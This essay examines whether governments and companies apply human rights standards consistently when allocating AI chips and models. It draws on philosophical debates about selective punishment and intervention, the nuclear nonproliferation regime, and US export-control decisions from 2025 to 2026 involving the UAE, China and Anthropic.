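Even a government that meets its own human rights standard can apply it unfairly. Suppose the hypothetical kingdom, which jails its critics and wants AI chips for its hospitals, borders a republic that jails about as many critics and wants the same chips for the same purpose. The kingdom has a defence treaty with the allocator and the republic doesn't. If the allocator supplies the kingdom but refuses the republic because of its jailed critics, it is being selective, because it applies a standard to one case and not to another that is alike in the relevant respects.

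Hypocrites treat themselves better than they treat others, while selective critics treat some people better than others who behaved the same way. *A Modest Defence of Somewhat Selective Outrage* (Piovarchy and Siskind, 2025) gives the example of Westerners who were far more outraged by terrorist attacks in France in 2015 than by a bombing in Turkey some months earlier. Nobody suspected these Westerners of terrorism, and their critics wanted them to care more about Turkey. People who call someone a hypocrite, by contrast, usually challenge that person's right to condemn anyone.

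Officials can fairly be called selective when they say they are judging human rights but treat similar records differently. A government that openly gives chips only to its allies is applying its announced standard consistently, though that standard may be a bad one. American officials gave military partnership as a reason when they promoted the United Arab Emirates in July 2026.

### Letting some of the guilty off

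Philosophers have argued about unequal treatment most closely in debates over the death penalty. Opponents said that American courts chose whom to execute partly by race and wealth. Van den Haag (1986), in *The Ultimate Punishment*, answered that guilt is personal, so a murderer who deserves to die is no less guilty because others escape execution. His execution is just even if a lottery picked him from among the guilty, and the injustice is that the others escaped. Van den Haag thought equality desirable, but less important than justice and impossible to achieve in full.

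On this view the republic has nothing to complain about. It jailed its critics, so it deserves the refusal, and the allocator's only mistake was to supply the kingdom.

Nathanson (1985), in *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?*, thought that it did. Stichter (2014), in *The Structure of Death Penalty Arguments*, describes his example of a college that catches three students plagiarising but punishes only one. Nathanson believed that this student suffers an injustice, and that if the college can't punish all three it should punish none. Traub (2009), in *Challenging Challenges*, discusses another of his examples, in which a traffic officer fines only the speeding drivers who have beards. Van den Haag imagined a city that puts parking tickets on cheap cars but never on expensive ones. The owners of the cheap cars are no less guilty, and he didn't think the city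 should abolish parking tickets.

The two men were partly answering different questions. Stichter distinguishes noncomparative justice, which depends only on whether people get what they deserve, from comparative justice, which also depends on how others in the same position are treated. A speeder with a beard can deserve his fine and still fairly complain that the officer tickets only bearded drivers.

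Telech and Tierney (2019), in *The Comparative Nonarbitrariness Norm of Blame*, explain why selective blame can be unfair. In their example, two adult children together steal $10,000 from their mother. She scolds both sternly but makes only one repay $5,000. Neither child gets more blame than he deserves, but she is unfair to the one who pays, because blame usually harms people and she has given less weight to his claim not to be harmed without good reason. A good enough reason might justify her choice, but the choice would still be unfair to him.

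Telech and Tierney accept that people may be arbitrary in choosing friends or a spouse, since nobody has a right to another person's friendship. An allocator could say the same about its chips, which no foreign state has a right to buy. That argument works for a company that prefers some customers to others, but much less well for a government that tells the republic it is refusing because of the jailed critics, since the government is then blaming the republic and penalizing it. The rule against arbitrary blame also applies to each blamer separately, so China's sale of chips to another state with the same record does not make a US refusal unfair to the republic.

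Traub reports a further argument from Laufer and Hsieh, which is stronger for AI than for the crimes they had in mind. When the city tickets only cheap cars, the owners of expensive cars keep money they can spend on other things, so the ticketed drivers fall behind them as well as paying the fine. Execution adds no such burden, because the dead cannot be made worse off. But if the kingdom and the republic are rivals, supplying chips only to the kingdom leaves the republic worse off than refusing both would. Nothing in the republic's own conduct justifies that extra loss.

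An allocator could restore equality by refusing both countries or by supplying both. Van den Haag would refuse both, which is clearly right for face-matching software that both interior ministries would use against protesters. Nathanson's preference for punishing nobody would mean supplying both, which is hard to defend when dissidents in both countries would suffer for it. Stichter points out that abolishing the death penalty would leave the same bias in deciding who gets life imprisonment. Similarly, officials who went easy on the kingdom under a human rights test would probably do the same under an end-use test, so dropping the human rights test would not end the favouritism.

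Nathanson replied that the death penalty is a special case because it is far more severe than other punishments and seems unnecessary for public safety. Severity and necessity can also help sort refusals of AI. Refusing surveillance software to secret police does them little harm and may protect many people, so it can be justified despite some unfairness in who else is refused. Arbitrariness counts heavily against refusing medical models to a whole country, because that harms patients and protects hardly anyone.

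Nathanson also doubted that courts could reliably tell which murderers deserved death, and argued that they should execute nobody if they couldn't. Van den Haag's lottery doesn't answer this objection, which concerns people who may not deserve the punishment at all. Stichter gives the example of poor defendants with incompetent lawyers. A small country with no lobbyists in Washington may be in a similar position, especially if a friendlier government gets a softer write-up in the reports that officials read. The country refused access may then have the better record of the two.

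### Choosing whom to rescue

Critics of humanitarian intervention, the use of force to stop atrocities in another country, ask why governments rescue some populations and abandon others. Chris Brown, an international relations scholar at the London School of Economics, defended such choices in *Selective humanitarianism* (2003) and again during the Libyan war in Duck of Minerva's *Theses on Consistency and Intervention* (2011). In the later piece, he argued that consistency is one virtue among several, and that the only consistent policy on intervention is never to intervene. Powerful states can't act everywhere, and there is no formula for deciding which disasters deserve attention, but a state that watches an atrocity it could have prevented shares the responsibility for it. Brown also thought mixed motives were normal. Libya had more oil than Côte d'Ivoire and was closer to Europe, and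 he considered both legitimate reasons to act there.

Crossley (2020) reviews and rejects this and other defences of selective intervention in *Consistency, Protection, Responsibility*. Some scholars treat rescue as charity, which a state may give or withhold. Lori Damrosch thought selective responses inevitable, and possibly preferable, because the states able to act are then also motivated to bear the costs. Lea Brilmayer objected that the police can't enforce every law either, yet nobody concludes that they may enforce the law only when they feel like it. Crossley agrees, and adds that governments have many means besides invasion, such as sanctions, diplomacy and relief, so they can protect people consistently without doing the same thing everywhere.

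Brown's argument is fairly persuasive for wars, because soldiers die in them and a government that has rescued one population may reasonably hesitate to rescue the next. But an allocator that refuses a licence loses some sales and perhaps some goodwill, and it can refuse the kingdom and the republic at the same time. "Never intervene" is also not a neutral choice for an allocator that licenses chips, since it has to answer every application and either answer affects someone. Crossley's point about having many means applies directly to AI, because an allocator can refuse chips to both countries and still offer a hosted model to hospitals in both.

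Crossley also rejects the defence of selective intervention that predictable intervention might encourage rebels to start wars they expect outsiders to win for them. Predictability is an advantage when allocating access to AI, because the allocator wants governments to know exactly what they would gain by freeing their prisoners.

### Which reasons excuse the difference

An allocator may treat similar records differently because it lacks the capacity to deal with all of them, because the consequences would differ, or because it favours one of the governments. Limited capacity is a good excuse up to a point. Piovarchy and Siskind argue that communities have limited time and effort for enforcing rules, and that if too many people break a rule at once, others will follow. It can therefore make sense to concentrate on rules that are well established and easy to recognise. By 2013, Syria's government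 had killed far more people with ordinary weapons than with chemical ones, but its use of chemical weapons caused much greater outrage. Governments can agree on what a chemical weapon is, even though they keep disagreeing about when killing civilians is legitimate, if ever.

By the same reasoning, an allocator could act on torture before mass surveillance, which is harder to define. This justifies enforcing one rule before another, but it gives hardly any reason to excuse one state that tortures and refuse another. Limited staff can explain why officials have not yet investigated the kingdom, but it does not excuse unequal treatment once they have a file showing the same arrests as in the republic.

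Different consequences are a better reason for treating similar records unequally, as long as they affect the people the test is meant to protect. If the kingdom lets inspectors into its hospitals and the republic refuses them, supplying only the kingdom is reasonable. Losing a naval base may matter a great deal, and might even lead to deaths, but it has nothing to do with the kingdom's prisoners. An allocator that supplies the kingdom to keep the base is making an exception to its human rights test, and should announce it as one, as British ministers did with fighter parts for Israel.

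Favouritism is the hardest reason for unequal treatment to excuse. Brown observes that most people overlook failings in friends that would upset them in enemies, and thinks this is easy to defend. It often is in private life, but an examiner who forgives her nephew's laziness at home shouldn't forgive it when she marks his paper, because the other candidates rely on her to be fair. Loyalty to an ally might justify criticising it privately rather than publicly, but it can't justify giving the ally's police a tool that would hurt people who never agreed to the alliance.

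| Reason for supplying the kingdom and refusing the republic | Does it excuse the difference? |
|---|---|
| Officials have had time to investigate only the republic | For a while, if they did not pick the republic because it was unfriendly |
| Only the kingdom accepts inspectors | Yes, because the risks differ |
| Refusing the kingdom would cost the allocator a naval base | Only as an exception that the allocator announces and limits |
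| The kingdom is a friend | No |

### Why a standing system is harder to excuse

Governments apply for chips and models year after year, and they watch how the allocator treats other applicants. The prospect of access gives a government a reason to reform only to the extent that reform improves its chance of getting it. Suppose a government values access at 100 units and keeping its critics in prison at 30. Freeing them is worthwhile for the government only if it raises the chance of access by more than 30 percentage points.

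| How the allocator treats the applicant | Chance of access without reform | Chance with reform | Gain from reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for everyone | 10% | 90% | 80 |
| Strongly favours it as an ally | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| Strongly disfavours it as a rival | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| Mildly favours it as an ally | 50% | 95% | 45 |

Strong favouritism removes the incentive to reform for allies, who get the chips anyway, and for rivals, who don't get them whatever they do. Mild favouritism leaves the incentive in place, so an imperfectly consistent test can still be useful. The numbers are invented, and some rulers would lose much more than 30 by reforming. No plausible quantity of chips would persuade a dictator to hold an election he expected to lose. But governments sometimes release prisoners or close a notorious jail to get something in return, and for decisions of that size the allocator's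 consistency probably matters.

Who has a fair complaint depends on why the allocator refused the republic. If it was punishing the republic for the arrests, the republic has the same complaint as the child who repaid his mother. If it was taking precautions because it expected the republic's police to get hold of the chips, the republic's government has a much weaker case, since giving chips to the kingdom's police doesn't make the republic's police less dangerous. The kingdom's dissidents then have a stronger complaint, because the allocator had the same evidence in their case and failed to protect them. The republic's patients can also complain if the allocator found a safe way to supply hospitals in the kingdom but never looked for one in the republic.

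Traub discusses McDermott's argument that an officer who fines only bearded drivers has lost his authority to fine anybody, so his fines are merely harm. Taken strictly, this would threaten almost every government, since all have some biased officials. The argument also applies only to punishment, so a biased allocator could still refuse the republic as a precaution.

A long series of decisions also gives outsiders evidence about the allocator's real criterion. Piovarchy and Siskind think that people who object to selective outrage are mainly objecting to the motives they suspect behind it. They advise against objecting without independent evidence of a bad motive, because a single uneven response can have many innocent explanations. That advice is sensible for one angry person or one rescue, but after several hundred licensing decisions, outsiders can compare countries with similar records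 and check whether allies were treated better. If they consistently were, limited staff is unlikely to explain it, and governments will conclude that an alliance does more for their access than improving their human rights record.

### How governments judge each other's records

James Lebovic and Erik Voeten (2006) studied which countries the UN Commission on Human Rights singled out for criticism between 1977 and 2001. During the Cold War, its choices depended a lot on countries' political alignments, power and membership of the commission. As the rivalry between its most powerful members eased, the commission became less selective, and a country's actual violations and treaty commitments mattered more. The UN replaced the commission in 2006, partly because governments with terrible records had won seats on it.

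Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun (2022) studied more than 50,000 recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments make recommendations on one another's human rights. They found that governments tend to press their rivals on subjects that threaten a regime's power or legitimacy, and to raise safer subjects with their friends. If an ally and a rival both hold political prisoners, the rival might be criticized for it while the ally is criticized over access to schools. Counting criticisms would miss this difference because both countries receive many.

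Piovarchy and Siskind list innocent reasons for criticising one government more than another, such as knowing the facts better or having more influence over it. Those reasons would lead governments to be tougher on their allies. But Terman and Voeten's earlier study of the same UN review found that governments are more lenient towards strategic partners, even though partners accept their criticism more readily than similar criticism from other states. Governments therefore hold back where they have the most influence, which looks much more like favouritism than a sensible use of limited effort.

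Selectivity can also harm a country in one institution and help it in another, depending on its relations with the states judging it. Since 2007 the UN Human Rights Council has had a permanent agenda item on Israel's conduct in the occupied territories, and none on any other state's. The United States, by contrast, has vetted Israeli military units under an easier procedure than it uses for other recipients of its military aid.

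States give up little by making the statements these studies examine. A licence decision involves money and military ties, so alliances may well influence it more. But licensing officials, unlike diplomats making recommendations in Geneva, work from written criteria.

### Two classes of nuclear state

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a permanent system that lets some states hold a technology that others may not. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

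The treaty classifies states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon by a set date, regardless of how their governments treat people. China qualified with a test in 1964, two years before the Cultural Revolution, in which the government's supporters persecuted millions. South Africa's apartheid government dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991 as a state without them, and it would have had to give them up to join whatever its record. The rule is unequal, but it applies the same date to everyone, so it is not selective in the way that supplying only the kingdom is. The fixed date makes the rule easy to apply, but it also means that a state can never join the privileged class through good behaviour.

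India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. From 1992 the group required all states except the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors before they could buy reactors or fuel. India, which had a weapons programme, refused. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group's 45 members exempted India from this rule. India agreed to put its civilian reactors under inspection, kept its military ones closed, and repeated its promise not to test.

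India arguably differed from the other countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had not passed weapons technology on, whereas the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The rules were meant to prevent exactly that. But Washington also wanted India as a partner against China, and American companies wanted to sell it reactors. Pakistan asked for the same terms and didn't get them. It then blocked talks on a treaty to stop producing material for bombs, and China sold it more reactors. No member left the Non-Proliferation Treaty over India's exemption, so the damage was smaller than some critics had feared. Still, countries that had given up weapons programmes to qualify for nuclear trade could see that India had got the trade and kept its weapons.

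In a 2005 joint statement with India, the Bush administration had called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology". The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had already criticised this way of sorting states in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999). He examined four claims that Western officials and journalists made about developing countries: that they were too poor for nuclear weapons, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lacked the technical maturity to be trusted, and that they lacked the political maturity. Gusterson argued that the same claims fitted the established nuclear powers. The United States had poverty of its own and a long list of nuclear accidents. In 1961, for example, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. Westerners treated such events at home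 as lapses, but took them as proof of immaturity elsewhere.

Gusterson's criticism undermines any list of trustworthy states based on reputation. It does not show that more countries should have the bomb, since American accidents are also a reason to want fewer bombs everywhere. A documented human rights record could be a better basis than reputation, because anyone can check whether the kingdom and the republic have jailed similar numbers of people. That advantage disappears if officials call the kingdom's arrests a lapse and the republic's arrests a sign of its character.

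The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a weapon before 1967, so no other country can qualify. Belfield's proposed agreement on chips borrows from the treaty but would admit any state whose regulation of AI passed inspection. A threshold test based on human rights could be open in the same way. A state that had jailed its critics, for example, could pass by freeing them.

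## Strategic motive and the allocation of AI since 2025

American officials use chip controls to stay ahead of China, keep the support of friendly governments and help American companies sell abroad. Some critics conclude that any talk of human rights is a cover. They may be right about the motive, but that wouldn't make the controls wrong, because people often do the right thing for selfish reasons.

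### Motive, intention and justification

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill argued that someone who saves a drowning man does right whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward, though the motive affects what we think of the rescuer. A clergyman objected that a tyrant might pull his enemy out of the sea only to torture him. Mill replied that the tyrant has a different intention, not just a different motive, because the rescue is the first step in something much worse.

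A motive is what moves someone to act, and an intention is what they are trying to bring about. A justification is whatever makes the act right, whether or not the person acting cares about it. Suppose the allocator refuses face-matching software to the hypothetical kingdom's interior ministry because it is angry that the kingdom let a rival's navy use its port. The refusal is still justified, since the police would have used the software on protesters. But if the allocator intends to get the port closed, it will hand over the software as soon as the kingdom closes it, and the police will then be able to use the software on protesters.

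A good test of whether an allocator cares about human rights is whether it applies its rule against its own interests, by refusing a friendly state with a bad record or supplying a rival whose record has improved. Refusing an abusive rival is weak evidence, since an allocator that cared nothing for human rights would do the same.

How an allocator treats an abusive ally is better evidence of its motive than how it treats an abusive rival, as these invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an observer thinks an allocator is equally likely to decide by human rights records or by alliances. Either kind would almost certainly refuse an abusive rival, so that refusal leaves the observer's estimate at 50 per cent. Suppose also that an allocator that decides by records would refuse an abusive ally 80 per cent of the time, and one that decides by alliances 10 per cent of the time. The chance that the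 allocator decides by records then rises to 89 per cent if it refuses the ally and falls to 18 per cent if it supplies the ally.

An allocator that fails this test may still have been right in every refusal it made. It is also unfair to judge an allocator by a human rights rule it never announced. One that says it is protecting national security should instead be judged on whether it still does so when a risky buyer offers a lot of money.

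### What officials said they were deciding by

| Decision | Criteria that officials or reporters gave | Human rights |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Protection of technology, alignment with US interests, data centre security | Named as a risk, and in promises required of some companies |
| Its repeal, announced May 2025 | Innovation, red tape, relations with other governments | Absent |
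| Nvidia H200 chips for China, January 2026 | American supply, the buyer's security procedures, testing | Absent from the conditions |
| Bar on foreign nationals using two Anthropic models, June 2026 | National security | Absent |
| G7 "trusted partners" talks, June 2026 | Cyber defence against rivals | Absent from reports of the talks |
| United Arab Emirates upgrade, July 2026 | Military partnership, investment, export controls | Absent |
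| Rule on renting chips abroad, November 2026 | The arms-embargo list, risk of diversion | Only through the embargo list |

Officials may have considered human rights even where this table does not mention them. They still weigh human rights when they review an individual licence application for a controlled item, but several of these decisions changed who has to apply.

### Three tiers

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, as Winter-Levy (2025) explains in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost without restriction, and a group of adversaries could buy practically none. Most countries were in the middle tier and could each import roughly 50,000 chips through 2027, or twice that if their government made an agreement with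 Washington.

According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards the national limit. The kingdom's hospitals, which want 2,000 chips, could have bought most of them without US officials asking about the kingdom's jailed critics.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) addresses human rights in two places. Its opening pages repeat a US intelligence assessment that AI could assist human rights violations, such as through mass surveillance, alongside the dangers of new weapons and cyberattacks. The rule also let companies based in the middle tier buy far more chips if they gained trusted status, which required them to meet security standards and promise not to use the chips to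 violate human rights, for example by large-scale surveillance. This end-use test would have applied to Emirati companies that Washington was courting.

Human rights records played no visible part in sorting the countries, though. The White House described the eighteen favoured partners as places with "robust technology protection regimes" and technology sectors aligned with American interests. Iceland, which got the best grade in the world from the Global Rights Project, was in the middle tier with Saudi Arabia. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were also in that tier. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) judged that these countries posed little risk of smuggling, so it is hard to see what security purpose their exclusion served. It also noted that the rule did not mention any way for a country to move up.

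Nobody found out whether officials would have enforced the human rights promises against a useful partner, because the Commerce Department dropped them along with the rest of the rule. On 13 May 2025, as President Trump began a visit to the Gulf, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which companies were due to start complying with two days later. It said that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

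The Carnegie Endowment article described the diffusion rule as a compromise between controlling AI, promoting American products and using chips as leverage over other governments. It suggested that Washington might ask for lower tariffs, more military spending or an end to investment in China's chip industry, among other things, in return for chips. Washington could also have asked for human rights improvements, since releasing prisoners is easier for a government than cutting ties with China. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the under secretary in charge of export controls told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule.

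### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is the most informative case because it is a close American partner with a poor human rights record. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life imprisonment in a mass trial of government critics. Ahmed Mansoor, the country's best-known human rights activist, has been in prison since 2017. Someone tried to plant spyware on his phone in 2016, so his case is directly relevant to how the government might use better surveillance tools.

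Two years after the mass trial, the United States moved the United Arab Emirates into the same export group as America's closest allies. The reasons given in the Federal Register include Emirati support for the American war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, adds that the country reaffirmed its promise to match its data centre projects at home with investment in American ones. The explanation of the rule never mentions human rights. The closest reference is the press release's statement that the Emirates is committed to preventing the "diversion and misuse" of American technology.

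The change removed human rights from the explanation and also ended human rights review for some exports. Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. They can also use a licence exception for many other goods, including crime control items such as police equipment. These exports don't require a licence application, which is when human rights would be reviewed.

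Emirati companies still have to get approval. The Commerce Department will judge them on American security and foreign policy interests, including their compliance abilities and "track record", which most naturally means a record of obeying export rules. A company with a good compliance record might therefore be judged favorably even if it had run surveillance cameras for the secret police.

The most important accusation against the Emirates concerns Sudan, where the army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. In January 2024 a UN panel of experts said that allegations that the Emirates were sending the RSF weapons through Chad were credible. A year later the US State Department determined that the RSF had committed genocide in Darfur, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on seven companies in the Emirates linked to the group. Senator Chris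 Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs said that the outgoing administration had confirmed to them that the Emirates were still arming the RSF.

The Emirati government denies supplying weapons to either side in Sudan's war and says its flights carried humanitarian aid. When Sudan sued the Emirates at the International Court of Justice for complicity in genocide, the Emirati government called the case a publicity stunt. The court dismissed the case in May 2025 because the Emirates had opted out of its jurisdiction when they joined the Genocide Convention. It never examined the evidence, so the ruling does not settle whether the allegation is true.

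If the allegation is true, it would matter even to an official who cared only about export controls. A government that secretly sends weapons into a war under an arms embargo is diverting them, and American officials fear that chips will be diverted too. Yet the rule praises the Emirates as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and does not discuss Sudan. Officials may have had intelligence that answered the allegation, but then they would have had good reason to mention it.

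Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) could not identify the security benefit either. The Emirates made no visible new security commitments, and the rule ended conditions Commerce had attached to earlier shipments. The article suggests that officials wanted to restart stalled investments and reward a vocal supporter in the Iran war. It also reports that the Emirati national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. In November 2025, after that purchase, Commerce authorised a large sale of advanced chips to G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the same official, and to Humain in Saudi Arabia. The order of events doesn't show that the purchase caused the approval. Humain got chips too, and the administration had wanted to sell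 to the Gulf from the start.

Saudi Arabia also has a defence relationship with Washington and a bad human rights record, but it did not get the upgrade. The decision therefore fits strategic usefulness in one war and large promises of investment better than it fits an alliance rule, and it does not follow a human rights rule.

### Chips for China, at a price

American restrictions on China are the usual example of security and human rights concerns supporting the same policy, but in 2025 the Trump administration loosened some of them while seeking a share of the revenue. In April it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could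 sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Officials argued that selling China somewhat older chips would keep its companies dependent on American technology. That is a serious strategic argument, and the limits on newer chips remained. But China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang had not changed, and if the controls had been based on a judgement about it, a share of Nvidia's revenue would have been no reason to relax them.

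Washington also traded away a rule that would have strengthened restrictions it had imposed explicitly because of Xinjiang. In 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, its register of buyers who need special permission, for their part in the repression there. They included the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition company SenseTime. In September 2025 Commerce extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, which would have made the restrictions harder to evade. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the extension. This was part of a trade truce in which China paused its new controls on rare earths, the metals that chip and magnet makers need. The parent companies stayed on the list.

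### Models for Americans only

A US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)).

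The rule was based on nationality and took no account of human rights records, alliances or uses. It treated a Danish hospital's security team and a Chinese intelligence officer alike, and placed both below any American. It may have made sense as an emergency measure if officials thought the flaw was dangerous and had no faster way to limit who could exploit it. Because the rule disrupted allies and an American company, it is better evidence of a real security concern, on the test of self-interest, than the Emirati upgrade was. However, Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon gives some reason to suspect another motive.

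The order restricting access to Mythos 5 did not last long. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that officials let selected American companies and agencies use the model on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. The European Union had obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days.

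The G7 summit in Evian, France, opened three days after the order. Representatives of several member countries asked the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models. They argued that allies with better models could better defend their networks against China and other rivals, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The talks, held around a dinner, produced no agreement. Washington later lifted the order, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos to partners abroad. Lifting the order restored most of what the allies had lost, but this was an American decision, and no scheme was in place to bind Washington next time.

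Nobody involved seems to have justified the "trusted" list on human rights grounds, although every G7 member is a democracy and "trusted" could have meant trusted to respect people's rights. Anyone making that argument would have had to explain why a rights-respecting country outside the G7, such as Uruguay, should not be on the list as well.

### The arms-embargo list

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad comes closest to using human rights as a criterion, though only indirectly, through the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries on that list, including Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan.

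Countries were put on the US arms embargo list for different reasons. The United States stopped selling arms to China after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Other embargoes began with UN resolutions about civil wars, or with American accusations of supporting terrorism. Nicaragua was added in 2024, with the State Department citing both repression and military cooperation with Russia. A human rights judgement from 1989 therefore still affects which companies may rent chips in 2026. But the list is not a reliable guide to how a country treats its people now, and several governments with terrible records, including Saudi Arabia and Egypt, have never been on it.

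Countries also leave the embargo list for political reasons. The United States embargoed Cambodia in 2021, citing Chinese military influence, corruption and human rights abuses. The White House lifted the embargo in October 2025, on the day President Trump presided over a peace agreement between Cambodia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then removed Cambodia from the embargo group in February. The State Department credited the country with pursuing peace and cooperating with Washington on defence. Cambodia was still holding opposition politicians and activists when it became able to rent American chips on easier terms.

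The November rule uses the list to address security risks, not to punish abuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's text cites better weapons, cyberattacks, stolen algorithms and disinformation, and its opening summary does not mention human rights or surveillance. The rule also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Brazil, a democracy, is included mainly because of the risk of diversion. American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports on the shipments, so the rule spares American cloud companies a burden that local competitors must carry.

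Still, the rule passes a version of the self-interest test for security, because it restricts paying customers of American chipmakers. It also applies to data centres everywhere, including in the Emirates. This restores a limit Just Security had feared was lost in July, when Chinese companies seemed likely to rent Emirati chips that no longer came with licence conditions. Unusually, the Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Agencies within one government can have different ideas of its interests, which is one reason to be careful about assigning it a single motive.

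Under the two 2026 rules, a company headquartered in Sudan cannot rent large amounts of American computing power without a licence. The Emirati government can buy the same chips without one, even though UN experts found credible the accusations that it armed one side in Sudan's war.

### Companies that choose their customers

Companies that allocate AI have interests too. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so it covers a Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent. Anthropic said that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that these customers could use its models to help build competing ones.

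Anthropic's ban is based on ownership and regime type. It excludes a Chinese-owned firm that designs wheelchairs but can allow a firm owned by an Emirati prince. An executive told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic would lose sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The ban also made it harder for Chinese rivals to train on Claude's answers. Money and principle each gave reasons for and against the decision, so an outsider can learn little from it about which of them settled it.

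In July 2025 *Wired* published a leaked message in which Amodei told Anthropic staff that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, though this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and MGX, the Emirati fund for AI, took part in a later round. Amodei distinguished between accepting money from such governments and building data centres on their territory, which he still considered dangerous. The distinction is defensible, because an investor without control can't order a model to track dissidents. But it also exempted the deals that would have been most expensive for Anthropic to refuse.

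Other companies' arguments also tend to match their financial interests. Oracle, which builds data centres around the world, called the diffusion rule the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Nvidia, which earns more when more countries can buy chips, lobbied hard against it. Both warned that Chinese suppliers would take the market. Amodei defended the approach in the *Wall Street Journal* with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so it probably gains when those developers have less computing power.

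A company's commercial interest in an argument does not make the argument wrong. Whether Chinese suppliers could have filled the gap in 2025 depended on how many chips Huawei could make, not on whether Oracle had data centres to sell. Claims that only the company could check, such as forecasts of lost sales, deserve less weight, and the rest can be judged on the evidence. The language of these arguments also needs checking. Chatham House notes that OpenAI's international project offers data centres on "democratic AI rails" in both Norway and the United Arab Emirates, although the United Arab Emirates is not a democracy.

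### Objections from China and developing countries

The Chinese government objects to sorting countries for access to AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. When the United States published the diffusion rule, China's commerce ministry accused it of abusing export controls and stretching the concept of national security. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

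China's conduct should be judged by the same standard as America's. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny for those used in advanced chips. China was using its near-monopoly on rare earths much as Washington had used its position in chips. Beijing could reply that it was retaliating, and it suspended the measure within weeks. But the episode suggests that China objects more to being excluded than to exclusion in general, though its complaint about American motives could still be accurate.

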